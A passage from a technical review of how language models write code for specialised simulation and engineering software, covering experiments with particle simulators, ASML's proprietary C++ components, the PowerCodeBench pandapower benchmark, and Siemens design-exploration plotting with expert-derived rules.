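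NotebookLM had the easier request because it had only one fault to fix and the correct version was in its documents, while AnythingLLM had to fix several faults at once with a much smaller model. Chat systems also include the earlier conversation in each new prompt, so the faulty file was still there when the model wrote the next one. The researchers suggested letting users return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue from there.

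The experiments involved only a handful of questions, so they give no success rate. After the tests, Google moved NotebookLM to a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the researchers saw syntax errors in later trials.

### Later systems for particle simulation

Newer local models can read far more than four short chunks. *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (2026) uses Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, nine times as many as the Stuttgart model. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is 524,288 tokens, roughly 500 times the length of AnythingLLM's four chunks. The model's standing instructions also include rules that a beginner might not know, such as that a run that simulates no particles is always an error, even if the program finishes normally.

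Other groups have put more work into preparing the documents. *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations* (2026) describes a knowledge base of 1.38 million words, prepared for an AI assistant for PHITS, which simulates radiation passing through matter. It includes 264,000 words of sample files and a separate file of recommended settings. A settings file like this would be a natural place for a rule about the speed of sound.

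The closest later work to the Stuttgart experiments is *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulates debris flows, fast-moving mixtures of water, mud and rock. It uses DualSPHysics, an open-source SPH program whose input files are also in XML. The system gives a language model instructions drawn from DualSPHysics's documentation and example code. The model turns a written description, a sketch or both into an input file. A fixed program then creates the initial particles and displays them, and the simulation starts only when the user approves.

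Sketches led to fewer kinds of failure than text alone, probably because a drawing shows the layout of a slope or barrier more clearly. Human help remained critical for settings specific to SPH, such as the speed of sound, which a DualSPHysics user must supply. DualSPHysics is open-source, so its files may have appeared in the model's training data, which would make this an easier test than Pasimodo in that respect.

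A fixed program can also write the input file, much as HAVEN's templates write testbenches. *GranularGPT* (2026) does this for LIGGGHTS, a simulator of grains such as sand. The system builds a structured description of the simulation and checks it. Fixed rules then translate the description into a complete input file, and the same description always gives the same file. This prevents faults like AnythingLLM's missing section and wrong attributes, provided the rules are right. The settings still take their values from the description, so a physically realistic but unsuitable number could pass through unchanged.

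*Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests that check valid code for mistakes by running each generated model and comparing its output over time with that of a reference simulation.

### Proprietary code at ASML

Closed software poses the same problem outside simulation, and most existing methods for private libraries also rely on retrieval, according to *To See is Not to Master* (2026). In *Gen-AI Meets Domain Expertise*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mundhra (2025) tested models on the code of ASML, a Dutch maker of machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers.

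The thesis concerns a department that measures the height of the wafer so that the machine can keep it in focus. The department's software includes small C++ components called garages, which store data or fetch it for other parts of the program. Garages follow a standard pattern, but writing one requires knowledge of many related files. Mundhra collected 156 existing garages and had models write each one again.

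For security reasons, he could use only models already available inside the company, and he chose Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. Each prompt had room for about 25,000 tokens of related files. A program found these by following the garage's import statements, which list the files it depends on, and then the imports of those files. It put the most direct dependencies first and used similarity to the prompt only to choose among files at the same distance, whereas AnythingLLM's search ranked passages by similarity alone.

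Mundhra compared prompts containing no example garages, one or several, and tried adding a step-by-step explanation to the examples. To score the results, he placed each new garage in the company's code and tried to build the whole project. His measure, build@*k*, is the share of garages for which at least one of *k* attempts builds.

| Prompt | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 2% | 8% |
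| One example | 7% | 25% |
| Several examples | 13% | 28% |
| One example with explanation | 12% | 24% |
| Several examples with explanations | 11% | 21% |

Examples made a large difference even though every prompt could include related files. Most garages still failed to build after five attempts. The model did not see the error messages between attempts, and Mundhra did not remove stray text around its code. A system that showed the model its errors or removed the stray text would probably score higher. Most of the garages that built had fewer than ten related files, but such garages were also the most common in the set.

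None of the generated garages passed its unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a component works. This result rests on little evidence because only 42 of the 156 garages had tests. With several examples and five attempts, 44 garages built, but only about eight of those had tests. When Mundhra read the untested garages, he judged many correct.

A successful build is also weak evidence that a garage works. CodeGemma, a small Google model trained for programming, built 55 per cent of the garages within five attempts, about twice the best result in the table. Many of its garages only declared their functions and left the contents for a developer to write. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Functional and Maintainable Code in Industrial Settings* (Mundhra, Valk and Izadi, 2025) reports the same problem in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which built more garages than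 the 32-billion version when both had three or five attempts. Gemma, the general-purpose model that CodeGemma is based on, often copied the example garage from the prompt.

The generated code also broke rules that ASML's developers follow without needing them stated in a prompt. When a garage could not find the requested data, the model usually returned an empty pointer, which refers to nothing. Many programmers would consider this good practice, but at ASML the code that calls a garage always expects an object, so an empty pointer can cause a failure later, far from its source. The department prefers the garage to report an error at once or return a special object explicitly marked as possibly empty. The model made this mistake most often when the prompt contained no example.

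## pandapower: measuring what documentation retrieval does for power-grid scripts

Wu and colleagues at the University of Exeter ran a controlled comparison, which the Stuttgart experiments could not offer. They tested the same models on the same 2,000 pandapower tasks and changed only the help provided. Utilities often can't send grid data to an outside company, so the researchers wanted to know how much documentation could improve a model that runs on a utility's own computers, without retraining.

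Models were already known to be weak in this field. *Enhancing LLMs for Power System Simulations* (2024) noted that GPT-4 had trouble building small grids in OpenDSS and coding simple power-flow problems, even though its training data covered both. It listed the rarity of such text as one possible explanation.

### The tasks

A program generated the tasks in the benchmark, PowerCodeBench, by combining 39 grids, 15 kinds of analysis and many wordings. The grids range from 4 to 9,241 buses, and many are standard research grids of the kind listed in pandapower's *Networks*, such as the IEEE and CIGRE test cases. For each task, a reference program calculated the answer, and the generator discarded the task if the calculation failed to converge or gave implausible voltages.

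Tasks differ in the number of steps and in how they identify the component to change. An explicit task gives the component's number. A rule-based task describes the component by an operating rule, such as "the most heavily loaded line", so the script has to find it. The table gives one paraphrased example of each level.

| Level | Tasks | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, one step | 600 | In a 200-bus grid, give transformer 51 two parallel units, switch off line 54 and find the lowest bus voltage. | 0.9861 |
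| Explicit, several steps | 600 | In a 30-bus grid, find the most loaded line by contingency analysis. Then put a 14-megawatt generator at bus 9, switch that line off and find the highest line loading. | 137.875% |
| Rule-based, one step | 400 | In a CIGRE high-voltage grid, add a parallel circuit to whichever line is most heavily loaded and find the loading of transformer 5. | 68.062% |
| Rule-based, several steps | 400 | In a 1,354-bus grid, switch off the generator producing the most power. If any line then exceeds 110.1%, switch off line 1066 too. Find the lowest voltage. | 0.9820 |

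Contingency analysis, the study from the village example, takes each component out of service in turn. Voltages are given as fractions of the nominal value, so 0.9861 means 1.39 per cent below nominal.

A script passes if it runs to the end and prints the right value. Whole numbers and yes/no answers must match exactly, and decimals must fall within the tolerance of about one per cent described earlier.

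Wu and colleagues tested fourteen models. Ten were open-weight, with 1.5 to 480 billion parameters, and four were mid-priced hosted models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4 Flash). In the main runs, the models had no tools, so they could not look anything up or run code before answering. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where the vendor allowed it.

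Without documentation, the open-weight models solved 5.8 per cent of the tasks on average with their first script. GPT-5.4 mini did best of the fourteen models, solving 24 per cent. Most scripts crashed. Even the strongest open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, wrote a script that ran to the end for 29 per cent of tasks. When a script from one of the larger models ran, it gave the right answer about half the time.

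### Four layers of knowledge

To find out what the models were missing, Wu and colleagues tested them on each of the 275 functions and classes in pandapower's documentation, using 2,080 questions in four layers.

1. **Recognition.** The model picks the real function name from four options, or the fake one.
2. **Recall.** The model writes the function's full name and its required parameters. Half the score is for the name. The other half is the number of parameters that appear in both the model's list and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. A model that lists two of three required parameters and one wrong one gets 2/4 for this half.
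3. **Comprehension.** The model answers multiple-choice questions about what the function does, what its parameters mean and what it returns.
4. **Application.** The model writes a few lines that call the function, and a program runs them.

Most models scored well on comprehension of the functions but could not reliably name or use them. Of the nine open-weight models with at least 7 billion parameters, eight scored above 0.90 on comprehension, but none reached 0.50 on application. The best open-weight score on recognition was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.25. One would expect this pattern if the models had learned what power-flow software does in general but had been trained on little code that uses pandapower.

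The researchers combined the four scores into one risk score for each model and function:

risk = Σ *w* × (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the model's score on a layer, *w* is that layer's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The table applies the researchers' weights to invented scores.

| Layer | Score *s* | Gap 1 − *s* | Weight *w* | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
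| Recall | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Comprehension | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Application | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| **Risk** | | | | **0.44** |

Nearly two thirds of this risk comes from application failures, where the model can identify what a function is for but can't write working code with it, so an example would help more than a description.

Across the ten open-weight models, recall was the layer most closely correlated with success on the full tasks (rank correlation 0.93). Application scores were a less reliable predictor. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest application score of all, 0.75, but solved only 4 per cent of the tasks without documentation. Writing a single call correctly is easier than combining several in one script.

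### Choosing what to add to the prompt

The researchers' own retrieval method, which this section calls selective documentation, uses these results to choose short pieces of text. Each function has up to four pieces, one per layer: a line with its name and purpose, its call signature, a description of its parameters and return values, and a short working example.

A separate program first predicts which functions a request needs. It combines keyword matching with a classifier that the researchers trained on 6,312 pairs of requests and function lists. Every piece of documentation then gets an injection score:

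injection score = *d* × max(*r*, *τ*) × *a* × *w*

- *d* is the predicted need for the function, from 0 to 1.
- *r* is the model's gap on that layer. It is zero if the model scored at least 0.5 and rises to 1 as the score falls to 0, so *r* = (0.5 − *s*) / 0.5 for lower scores.
- *τ* is a minimum that keeps a piece in the running when the function is almost certainly needed, even if the model seems to know it.
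- *a* increases for requests with signs of complexity, such as several changes or a condition.
- *w* is the layer weight from the risk formula.

If the predicted need for the function in the table above is 0.9, it is high enough to trigger the minimum for the first two layers. With the researchers' starting values for *a*, the scores are as follows.

| Piece of documentation | *r* | *τ* | *a* | *w* | Injection score |
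|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and purpose | 0 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Call signature | 0 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Parameters and return values | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Working example | 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The working example has by far the highest score. The program then divides each score by the square root of the text's length, which favours short pieces, and adds pieces in order until it reaches a fixed token limit. It limits the number of working examples and leaves out functions that belong to a different kind of study from the one requested.

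The prompt can also include boundary cards, which are short notes about conventions that involve more than one function. For example, one card covers where pandapower stores the loading of each line. The cards and some of the matching rules are written for pandapower, so using the method with another library requires new ones.

### What each kind of documentation achieved

The table shows the average results of the ten open-weight models on all 2,000 tasks, before any repair.

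| Documentation in the prompt | First-pass accuracy | Average prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 182 |
| Function names only | 9.0% | 248 |
| Keyword retrieval | 11.0% | 4,189 |
| Dense retrieval | 12.1% | about 3,700 |
| Selective documentation | 36.7% | 1,451 |
| All layers for the predicted functions | 38.1% | 3,513 |

Keyword retrieval ranks documentation entries by the words they share with the request. Dense retrieval is the embedding search described in the first section. Both methods took the ten highest-ranked entries from the same documentation and used the same program to format them.

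Selective documentation helped every model. Its average was only 1.4 points below that of the prompt with every layer, and it used 41 per cent as many tokens. Giving only function names was risky, since it raised the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from 2 to 16 per cent but lowered the largest Llama model from 13 to 4 per cent. A small model also gained from seeing a function's name in Jain and colleagues' cloud experiments, but in those the search was perfect and the model had only one call to write.

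The four-layer test contributed less to these results than its place in the formula suggests. Wu and colleagues ran a control that treated every model as knowing nothing, so *r* was always 1. This changed the prompts for 33 to 64 per cent of tasks, but average accuracy differed by at most 1.2 points, which is within the range of chance. The test is useful for comparing models and finding their weak spots, but the control gives no sign that it makes scripts more accurate. Most of the gain must come from other parts of the method, such as predicting the right functions and supplying the notes on conventions.

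### Why similarity search did so much worse

Prompt length doesn't explain the difference, because both searches put more text in the prompt than selective documentation did. When the researchers cut dense retrieval to the same length as the selective prompts, it did even worse on seven of the ten models. They concluded that the problem was which text was chosen.

In a separate comparison of rankings, the embedding model put only 33 per cent of the functions a task needed in its top ten, while the trained predictor put 72 per cent there. Similarity is a poor guide because a request describes a grid and a change to it, not the functions the script must call. The first example in the task table mentions a transformer and a line, which probably match the entries for creating transformers and lines. The script needs neither of those, only the function that loads the 200-bus grid, two edits to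 tables and `runpp`.

Missing functions can't be the whole explanation, though. In the same comparison, a simple keyword ranking found 60 per cent of the needed functions, but the closely related keyword retrieval solved only 11 per cent of the tasks. Neither search included the boundary cards or the rule that excludes functions from the wrong kind of study. A script can call every function correctly and still crash because it looks for a result in a column that doesn't exist.

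The trained predictor was also adjusted to suit the benchmark's requests, an advantage that a new user might not have. Its training requests were mostly about building grids, while the benchmark's are mostly about analysing them, so the researchers used the benchmark's requests, without their answers, to give more weight to the kinds of function that the predictor expected them to need. Without this adjustment, selective documentation improved accuracy by 27.8 points instead of 31. On 20 requests written by power engineers, the adjustment raised the share of needed functions found from 49 to 65 per cent. On 84 rewritten requests from pandapower's online community, many of which were about building grids, it lowered the share slightly.

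Selective documentation followed by repair also worked when people rewrote 80 of the tasks in the less uniform language of grid operators. It raised accuracy by an average of 35 points for open-weight models with at least 7 billion parameters.

### The failures that remained

Two power engineers independently classified 100 failed scripts, which a program had drawn from 89,420 recorded failures. The scripts covered all sizes of model, several kinds of prompt and every kind of analysis. The engineers agreed on 97, and the ranges in the table reflect their disagreement on the other three.

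| Cause of failure | Scripts |
|---|---|
| A function, attribute or import path that does not exist | 47–48 |
| A real parameter or result table used wrongly | 11–13 |
| An error in the workflow or the engineering logic | 28 |
| The output format or the computing environment | 9–10 |
| An error in extracting the number | 1–2 |
| An ambiguous task | 1–2 |

Workflow errors included leaving out an analysis and using the wrong grid. Some scripts also used improvised updates instead of the requested pandapower controller, which feeds a series of values into the grid over time.

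Documentation changed this mix. Of 20 sampled scripts that had no documentation in the first prompt and still failed after repair, 10 contained invented or misused parts of pandapower. Of 20 that failed after selective documentation and repair, only 3 or 4 did, and workflow errors were the largest group. These samples are too small for precise percentages. The shift also doesn't mean that documentation causes workflow errors, because an invented name can hide a script's other mistakes, as in the village example.

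Rule-based tasks stayed hard even with selective documentation. The table shows first-pass accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | Explicit, one step | Explicit, several steps | Rule-based, one step | Rule-based, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 30.7% | 30.3% | 11.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.5% | 61.2% | 40.8% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 68.3% | 50.0% | 46.0% | 33.8% |
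| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | 67.0% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 40.8% |

Extra steps lowered accuracy for only some models, but every model did worse when it had to infer which component the request referred to.

The CIGRE task in the first table shows why. "Most heavily loaded" refers to the grid before the change, so the script must first run a power flow and find the line with the highest loading in the result table. It then has to add a parallel circuit to that line, run a second power flow and read the loading of transformer 5. The request mentions only the second power flow. The first is an implicit dependency, like the missing calculation in the village script, and a documentation entry for `runpp` or for the line table doesn't include it. Documentation can give the model the right call for each step, but the model has to work out the steps from the operating rule itself.

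Results also varied with the type of analysis. Without help, most models solved almost none of the tasks on fault currents or on state estimation, which works out the condition of a grid from measurements. These tasks need the specialised functions `calc_sc` and `estimate`, and the models also did badly on both functions in the knowledge test. Fault-current tasks were among the tasks that gained most from documentation and repair, but no size of local model solved 70 per cent of them consistently.

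### Repair

After the first script, the models had up to three further attempts. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of helping them correct their scripts. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten open-weight models after these attempts.

| | No documentation at first | Selective documentation at first |
|---|---|---|
| First script | 5.8% | 36.7% |
| Repair with the error message only | 11.7% | 45.3% |
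| Repair with documentation every time | 12.3% | 47.1% |
| Routed repair | 14.3% | 47.0% |
| Routed repair with notice of wrong values | 15.4% | 49.2% |

Self-debugging with the error message alone is a poor substitute for documentation, because an `AttributeError` shows that a name is wrong but the model still has to know the right one. The models reached 11.7 per cent after three rounds of self-debugging, compared with 36.7 per cent on the first attempt with selective documentation. Over the three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, while the largest Llama model rose from 13 to 28 per cent.

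In routed repair, a program reads the error and decides what to send the model. For a syntax error, it sends only the error message. If the failing line contains a function that the model called wrongly, it adds a short description of that function's parameters and return values. If the error involves a result table or another general convention, it adds the relevant boundary card. When the first prompt already had selective documentation, routed repair was as accurate as adding documentation every time and used about a fifth as much.

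None of these methods can correct a silent failure. In the last row of the table, the program notifies the model when its value is wrong, without revealing the right one, and adds notes on the functions and tables that the script uses. This raised accuracy by another 2 points on average and by 6 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The program detected wrong values by comparing them with the reference result. An engineer with a new problem has no reference result and would need another way to check the answer, such as grid measurements, a second solver or a test for physically impossible values. Without such a check, the 47.0 per cent is the better estimate of what a user can expect.

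With the full method, which included telling models when their values were wrong, the hosted models solved between 52 and 64 per cent of the tasks. Open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, which ran on two or four graphics processors in tests of speed and energy use, solved 57 to 60 per cent. Extended reasoning also helped but did not make documentation unnecessary. In a smaller test of 200 tasks, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's first-pass accuracy without documentation from 25 to 40.5 per cent, and with the full method added, the model solved 68 per cent.

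### Trials with two other simulators

Wu and colleagues then tried selective documentation on OpenDSS, which simulates local distribution grids, and PyPSA, a Python library for larger transmission systems. They prepared new documentation, knowledge tests and a set of 90 tasks for each. They compared three models' first-pass accuracy with no documentation, with selective documentation and with broad retrieval (the dense retrieval from the pandapower experiment).

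| Tool and model | None | Selective | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDSS, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 17.8% | 15.6% | 66.7% |
| OpenDSS, Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| OpenDSS, DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 6.7% | 37.8% | 75.6% |
| PyPSA, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 40.0% | 57.8% | 54.4% |
| PyPSA, Llama 3.1 70B | 5.6% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| PyPSA, DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 68.9% | 81.1% | 94.4% |

Here broad retrieval did better than selective documentation in five of the six cases, although one of those five differences, and the difference in the one case where selective documentation did better, are small enough to be chance. Broad retrieval also used about ten times as much documentation. It may have done better partly because these manuals were small, with 76 entries for OpenDSS and 67 for PyPSA against 275 for pandapower, so ten retrieved entries covered a much larger share of each manual. The function predictor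 also had no training examples for the new libraries.

Broad retrieval's advantage came only partly from the extra text. When it had to use prompts as short as the selective ones, it lost much of its lead but remained clearly ahead in two of the three OpenDSS cases.

The Qwen model's results on OpenDSS show that a model can know a function name when asked for it directly and still not use it in a longer program. In the knowledge test, Qwen wrote 72 of the 76 function names correctly, so the selective method gave it little documentation about names. But when it wrote full scripts for control devices such as voltage regulators, 17 of its 18 programs crashed because they used names that don't exist, such as `Bus.kvar` where the script needed `Circuit.TotalPower`. With broad retrieval, 6 of the 18 crashed. The Llama model did much worse in the knowledge test, so it received more documentation,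 and only 2 of its programs crashed.

The researchers changed one rule so that the names and signatures of the functions a request needs always get a minimum priority. On the same OpenDSS tasks, Qwen's score rose from 16 to 41 per cent and DeepSeek's from 38 to 69, and all 18 control-device scripts ran. All three models still scored lower than with broad retrieval, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. The researchers designed the change after seeing failures on these tasks, so the result doesn't show that it would work on another library. For a new tool, they advise starting with broad retrieval and switching to selective documentation only after tests with complete scripts.

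*PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for ANDES, another grid simulator. It also retrieves larger passages, in this case runs of neighbouring pages from the manual, because small chunks lose their context, as the truncated chunk in the Pasimodo experiment did. In addition, it loads the user's grid and adds the actual component names, and the buses they connect to, to the prompt. She, Chen and colleagues report that this removes errors in which the model guesses a component's name. No manual could supply this information, since it differs from one grid to the next.

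### Did the right numbers come from the right analysis?

Wu and colleagues measured how often a script printed the expected number without doing what the engineer asked. They compared 170 pairs of scripts. In each pair, the same model had solved the same task once with the full method and once with only error messages to help it, and both scripts had printed an accepted answer. Of the scripts written with the full method, 87.6 per cent performed the requested analysis, compared with 65.9 per cent of those written with error messages alone.

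Comparing pairs is important because the full method also solves harder tasks, so comparing all accepted scripts would mix the effect of the method with the difficulty of the tasks. The difference was largest for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Among their 30 pairs, 53 per cent of the scripts written without documentation followed the wrong analysis, compared with 7 per cent of those written with it.

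Engineers sometimes ask for a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that ignores losses and voltage differences. In pandapower this is a separate function, `rundcpp`. One model instead wrote `runpp(method='dc')`, which looks reasonable. The function ignored the extra setting without raising an error and ran the ordinary, more exact calculation. The two results can be within one per cent of each other, in which case the benchmark would accept the wrong one. On a heavily loaded grid they may differ much more.

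Other scripts used the wrong grid, left out a requested change, made a sign error or read the wrong column. The reviewers counted a missing change as an error even if it did not affect the number in that task, because it could matter on another grid.

A program first re-ran each script and checked whether the grid and its changes matched the request, whether the right solver had run and converged, whether the power balanced and the voltages were plausible, whether the printed value came from the right place, and whether that value changed when the grid did. The last check catches scripts that print a number the model wrote in advance. Two engineers then independently reviewed the flagged scripts, and others tried to overturn each finding that an analysis was wrong. The researchers also examined the scripts the program had not flagged.

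The automatic checks caught about 90 per cent of the wrong analyses, but the engineers confirmed fewer than half of the flags. An engineer can therefore use the checks to decide which scripts to read first, but the checks alone aren't enough to approve or reject a script. Making the tolerance ten times stricter removed about 40 per cent of the wrong analyses and fewer than 2 per cent of the correct ones, but this requires a trusted answer to compare against.

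In the broader sample of open-weight scripts, 81.5 per cent of the accepted answers came from the requested analysis. Average accuracy after repair was 49.2 per cent, so the models properly solved roughly 40 per cent of the tasks. The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct analysis, was rarer. Of 100 scripts that ran but failed the numerical test, 8 had done the right analysis but presented the answer in a form that the benchmark did not accept.

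### Newer models with tools

In these experiments, Wu and colleagues tested mid-tier models without tools, when stronger models were already available. An engineer today would more likely use an agent, a model that can run its script, read the result and change the script before it answers. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, gave 352 of the PowerCodeBench tasks to several agents. Their company makes one of the systems compared.

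They used a stricter score than Wu and colleagues. Half of it depends on evidence that the agent ran the required study on the correct grid, a quarter on the right answer and a quarter on how close the answer was. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-6.1 sol, scored 94.9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 78.5 per cent. Power-Agent, which adds pandapower, ready-made tools and written instructions for power studies to Claude Code, scored 97.5 per cent with the same underlying model. The company's own system reached 99.2 per cent, but its developers had extended its tools when the benchmark included a study the tools did not yet cover.

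These scores are weaker evidence about pandapower scripts than they seem, because Codex and Claude Code had general mathematical libraries but not pandapower. They wrote their own grid calculations, so they had no chance to call a pandapower function that doesn't exist. Power-Agent is a closer test. It wrote its own pandapower code for 503 of a larger set of 519 tasks that included these 352. It followed one of the written instructions in 409 tasks and called the ready-made pandapower tools in only 46. A strong model with a working copy of the library and some written guidance therefore rarely fails on these tasks. The experiment can't show how much of the 19-point lead over plain Claude Code came from the guidance and how much from having pandapower. The scoring may also have favoured Power-Agent, because a program recorded its calculations automatically while Claude Code had to report its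 own.

Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, also found that the strongest agents scored close to the maximum on 41 kinds of small power-engineering task, though a smaller open model did worse. These tasks don't require pandapower either.

Huang and colleagues also found that the request in 156 of the benchmark's 352 tasks left out a quantity or choice on which the answer depended, and they added it before testing the agents. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, whose models had to guess the missing detail. Wu and colleagues had found such defects much less often, in 38 of 610 accepted answers they audited. But a model that guesses wrongly usually fails the numerical test, so an audit of accepted answers would miss many of these cases. The missing details probably lowered all of Wu and colleagues' scores, but they can't explain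 the large differences between kinds of documentation, since every model received the same requests with each kind.

Trashchenkov suggests checking the tasks that every agent fails as an easy way to find faulty ones. In his own benchmark, this check exposed an error in the program that marked the answers.

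## Siemens plotting scripts: expert rules missing from the manual

The pandapower tests had numerical answers, so a program could mark them. A plot has no single right answer, and a script can plot the correct data in a way that is useless to the engineer. Ulan uulu and colleagues worked on this problem at Siemens, using a commercial design exploration program that they do not name.

Design exploration means simulating a product many times with different dimensions and materials to find the version that does best on one or more objectives, such as low weight or high strength. The engineer then compares the designs, mostly using three kinds of plot. A history plot shows how a quantity changed from one design to the next. A 2D relation plot shows two quantities against each other, with one point per design. A parallel plot has an axis for every variable and draws each design as a line across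 all of them.

### Valid scripts, unreadable plots

When the researchers asked language models for such plots without further help, the models kept writing scripts that used two general plotting libraries, matplotlib and seaborn. The Siemens program runs Python scripts but cannot use these libraries. A request for a history plot contains no sign of this limit, and matplotlib is a sensible choice in most public Python code that draws a plot.

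Retrieval solved this problem. When the researchers let the model draw on technical manuals and example scripts, all twelve evaluators marked every script it produced as valid, for an average score of 1.00 out of 1.00. The full system, which also had expert rules, got the same score.

The plots were very different. For a study of car batteries, the system with retrieval alone drew a history plot of 14 parameters on one vertical axis, which ran from −1E+99 to 2E+98. On that axis, a fall in battery mass from 400 to 350 kilograms would be far too small to see, so the curves look flat. The system made the same mistake with a study of electric motors.

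No battery has a property of that size. The value is probably a placeholder that the program stores when a simulation fails, and an experienced engineer would automatically leave it out. The script called valid functions and ran to the end, so the failure was silent, although anyone who looked at the plot would notice it.

### Interviews with two experts

To find out what the manuals lacked, the researchers interviewed an expert on the Siemens program and an expert on visualisation separately, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked how each expert usually makes a plot, then discussed example tasks, which can bring out habits that people don't think to mention.

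The program expert's first rule was to check convergence before any other analysis. An objective has converged when the search stops finding better values for it. This differs from solver convergence, which concerns a single simulation. If the best design is still improving, the study isn't finished, and a plot comparing designs may lead the engineer to choose one too early. The expert wanted rules that hold for any kind of physics, because the program's users study problems ranging from fluid flow to mechanical stress.

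The visualisation expert gave rules for drawing the history plot:

- Show at most two variables, objectives or responses.
- Use a solid line for an objective that has converged and a dashed line for one that has not.
- Always show the best design for reference.
- Put related objectives on the same plot, and make clear which one is primary.

These rules are unstated, like the one for choosing the speed of sound in Pasimodo. A manual can explain how to draw a dashed line without explaining when an engineer should use one. The 14-parameter plot broke the two-variable limit, but a plot within that limit could still be unreadable if one of its variables contained a placeholder.

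Ulan uulu and colleagues report that their two experts stated clear rules directly, which made the rules easy to use. However, interviews collect only what an expert can state. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how this limit held back the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. The specialists often could not put into words the knowledge behind their judgements. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) explores an alternative, in which a language model infers this unspoken knowledge from decisions that experts have made.

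### Functions for some rules, prompt text for others

The researchers turned rules with a clear if-then form, such as the convergence check, into Python functions. They considered the visualisation expert's guidelines a matter of judgement, so they wrote them into the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request. In early tests, the functions alone produced plots that offered little insight, and the model alone produced plots that did not suit the field.

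Suppose an engineer types "Please generate a history plot to check convergence", one of the requests in the study. A classifier identifies the type of request and runs the functions for it. The convergence function might compare the best battery mass found so far with the best found 50 designs earlier, and report convergence if the difference is below 0.1 per cent. (These figures are invented because the study's functions are unpublished.) It might report that the mass has converged but the torsional frequency, which measures resistance to twisting vibration, has not. The system adds this report to the prompt, along with the drawing guidelines and the retrieved examples, and the model writes a script that plots mass as a solid line and frequency as a dashed one.

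The report describes this engineer's data, which no manual could do. She and colleagues similarly added the component names from a user's power grid to the prompt. The function also means the model doesn't have to decide whether a long series of numbers has levelled off.

The division is less clear-cut than the researchers suggest. The two-variable limit and the dashed line are as precise as the convergence rule, so a program could apply them or check for them in the finished script. Putting them in the prompt only makes the model more likely to follow them. The difference was large in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), which compared ways of choosing the scenario in a clinical guideline that fits a patient. Adding the guideline's rules to the prompt raised exact agreement with the reference from 38.3 to 59.5 per cent, while running the same kind of logic as code gave 79.9 per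 cent. Neither worked examples nor more reasoning closed the gap.

Plots also need guidance that no simple function can replace, such as putting readability before decoration, so that guidance has to go in the prompt. A classifier can help by leaving out rules that don't apply. *TellOnce* (2026) studied coding agents that learn rules from users' corrections. Giving the agent only the relevant rules reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points, and checking whether it had followed them reduced violations further.

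### How the evaluators rated the plots

In the evaluation, a mechanical engineer with one year of experience in simulation and little in visualisation used the system after a 30-minute introduction. A visualisation specialist with 20 years of experience then compared the plots with ones made by people.

The system did best on the history plot. The person who drew that plot by hand used solid lines for every objective, which hid the one thing the plot was meant to show. On the other two plots, the system did better than retrieval alone but missed things the human expert had seen. In a 2D relation plot of mass, cost and vibration, the expert used colour to pick out a cheap steel design among lighter aluminium ones. In a parallel plot, the expert showed that an unusual design used aluminium for most components and had no battery glue. The system could not detect outliers. None of the published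 interview rules covers either observation, and both depend on recognising which designs are interesting.

In the second part, twelve people rated scripts for five scenarios. They included a simulation expert with 20 years of experience, several software engineers and a business economist with one year of Python. The main score was output quality, from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated each script once. The table gives the average human score, with the standard deviation (a measure of how far the evaluators differed) in brackets. The figures come from the study's tables, which differ in places from its text.

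| Scenario | Retrieval only, people | Retrieval only, Claude | Full system, people | Full system, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, parallel plot | 0.75 (0.87) | 1 | 2.75 (0.62) | 3 |
| Battery, 2D relation plot | 1.17 (1.19) | 0 | 2.00 (1.21) | 3 |
| Battery, history plot | 0.50 (0.67) | 0 | 2.75 (0.62) | 3 |
| Motor, history plot | 0.42 (0.90) | 0 | 3.00 (0.00) | 3 |
| Suspension arm, 2D relation plot | 1.42 (1.24) | 0 | 2.50 (1.00) | 3 |
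| **Average** | **0.85** | **0.2** | **2.60** | **3.0** |

The gain was largest for history plots, where the experts' rules were most specific. For the motor, the full system chose two related quantities, torque and efficiency, plotted each on its own axis and marked convergence with the line style. All twelve evaluators gave it full marks.

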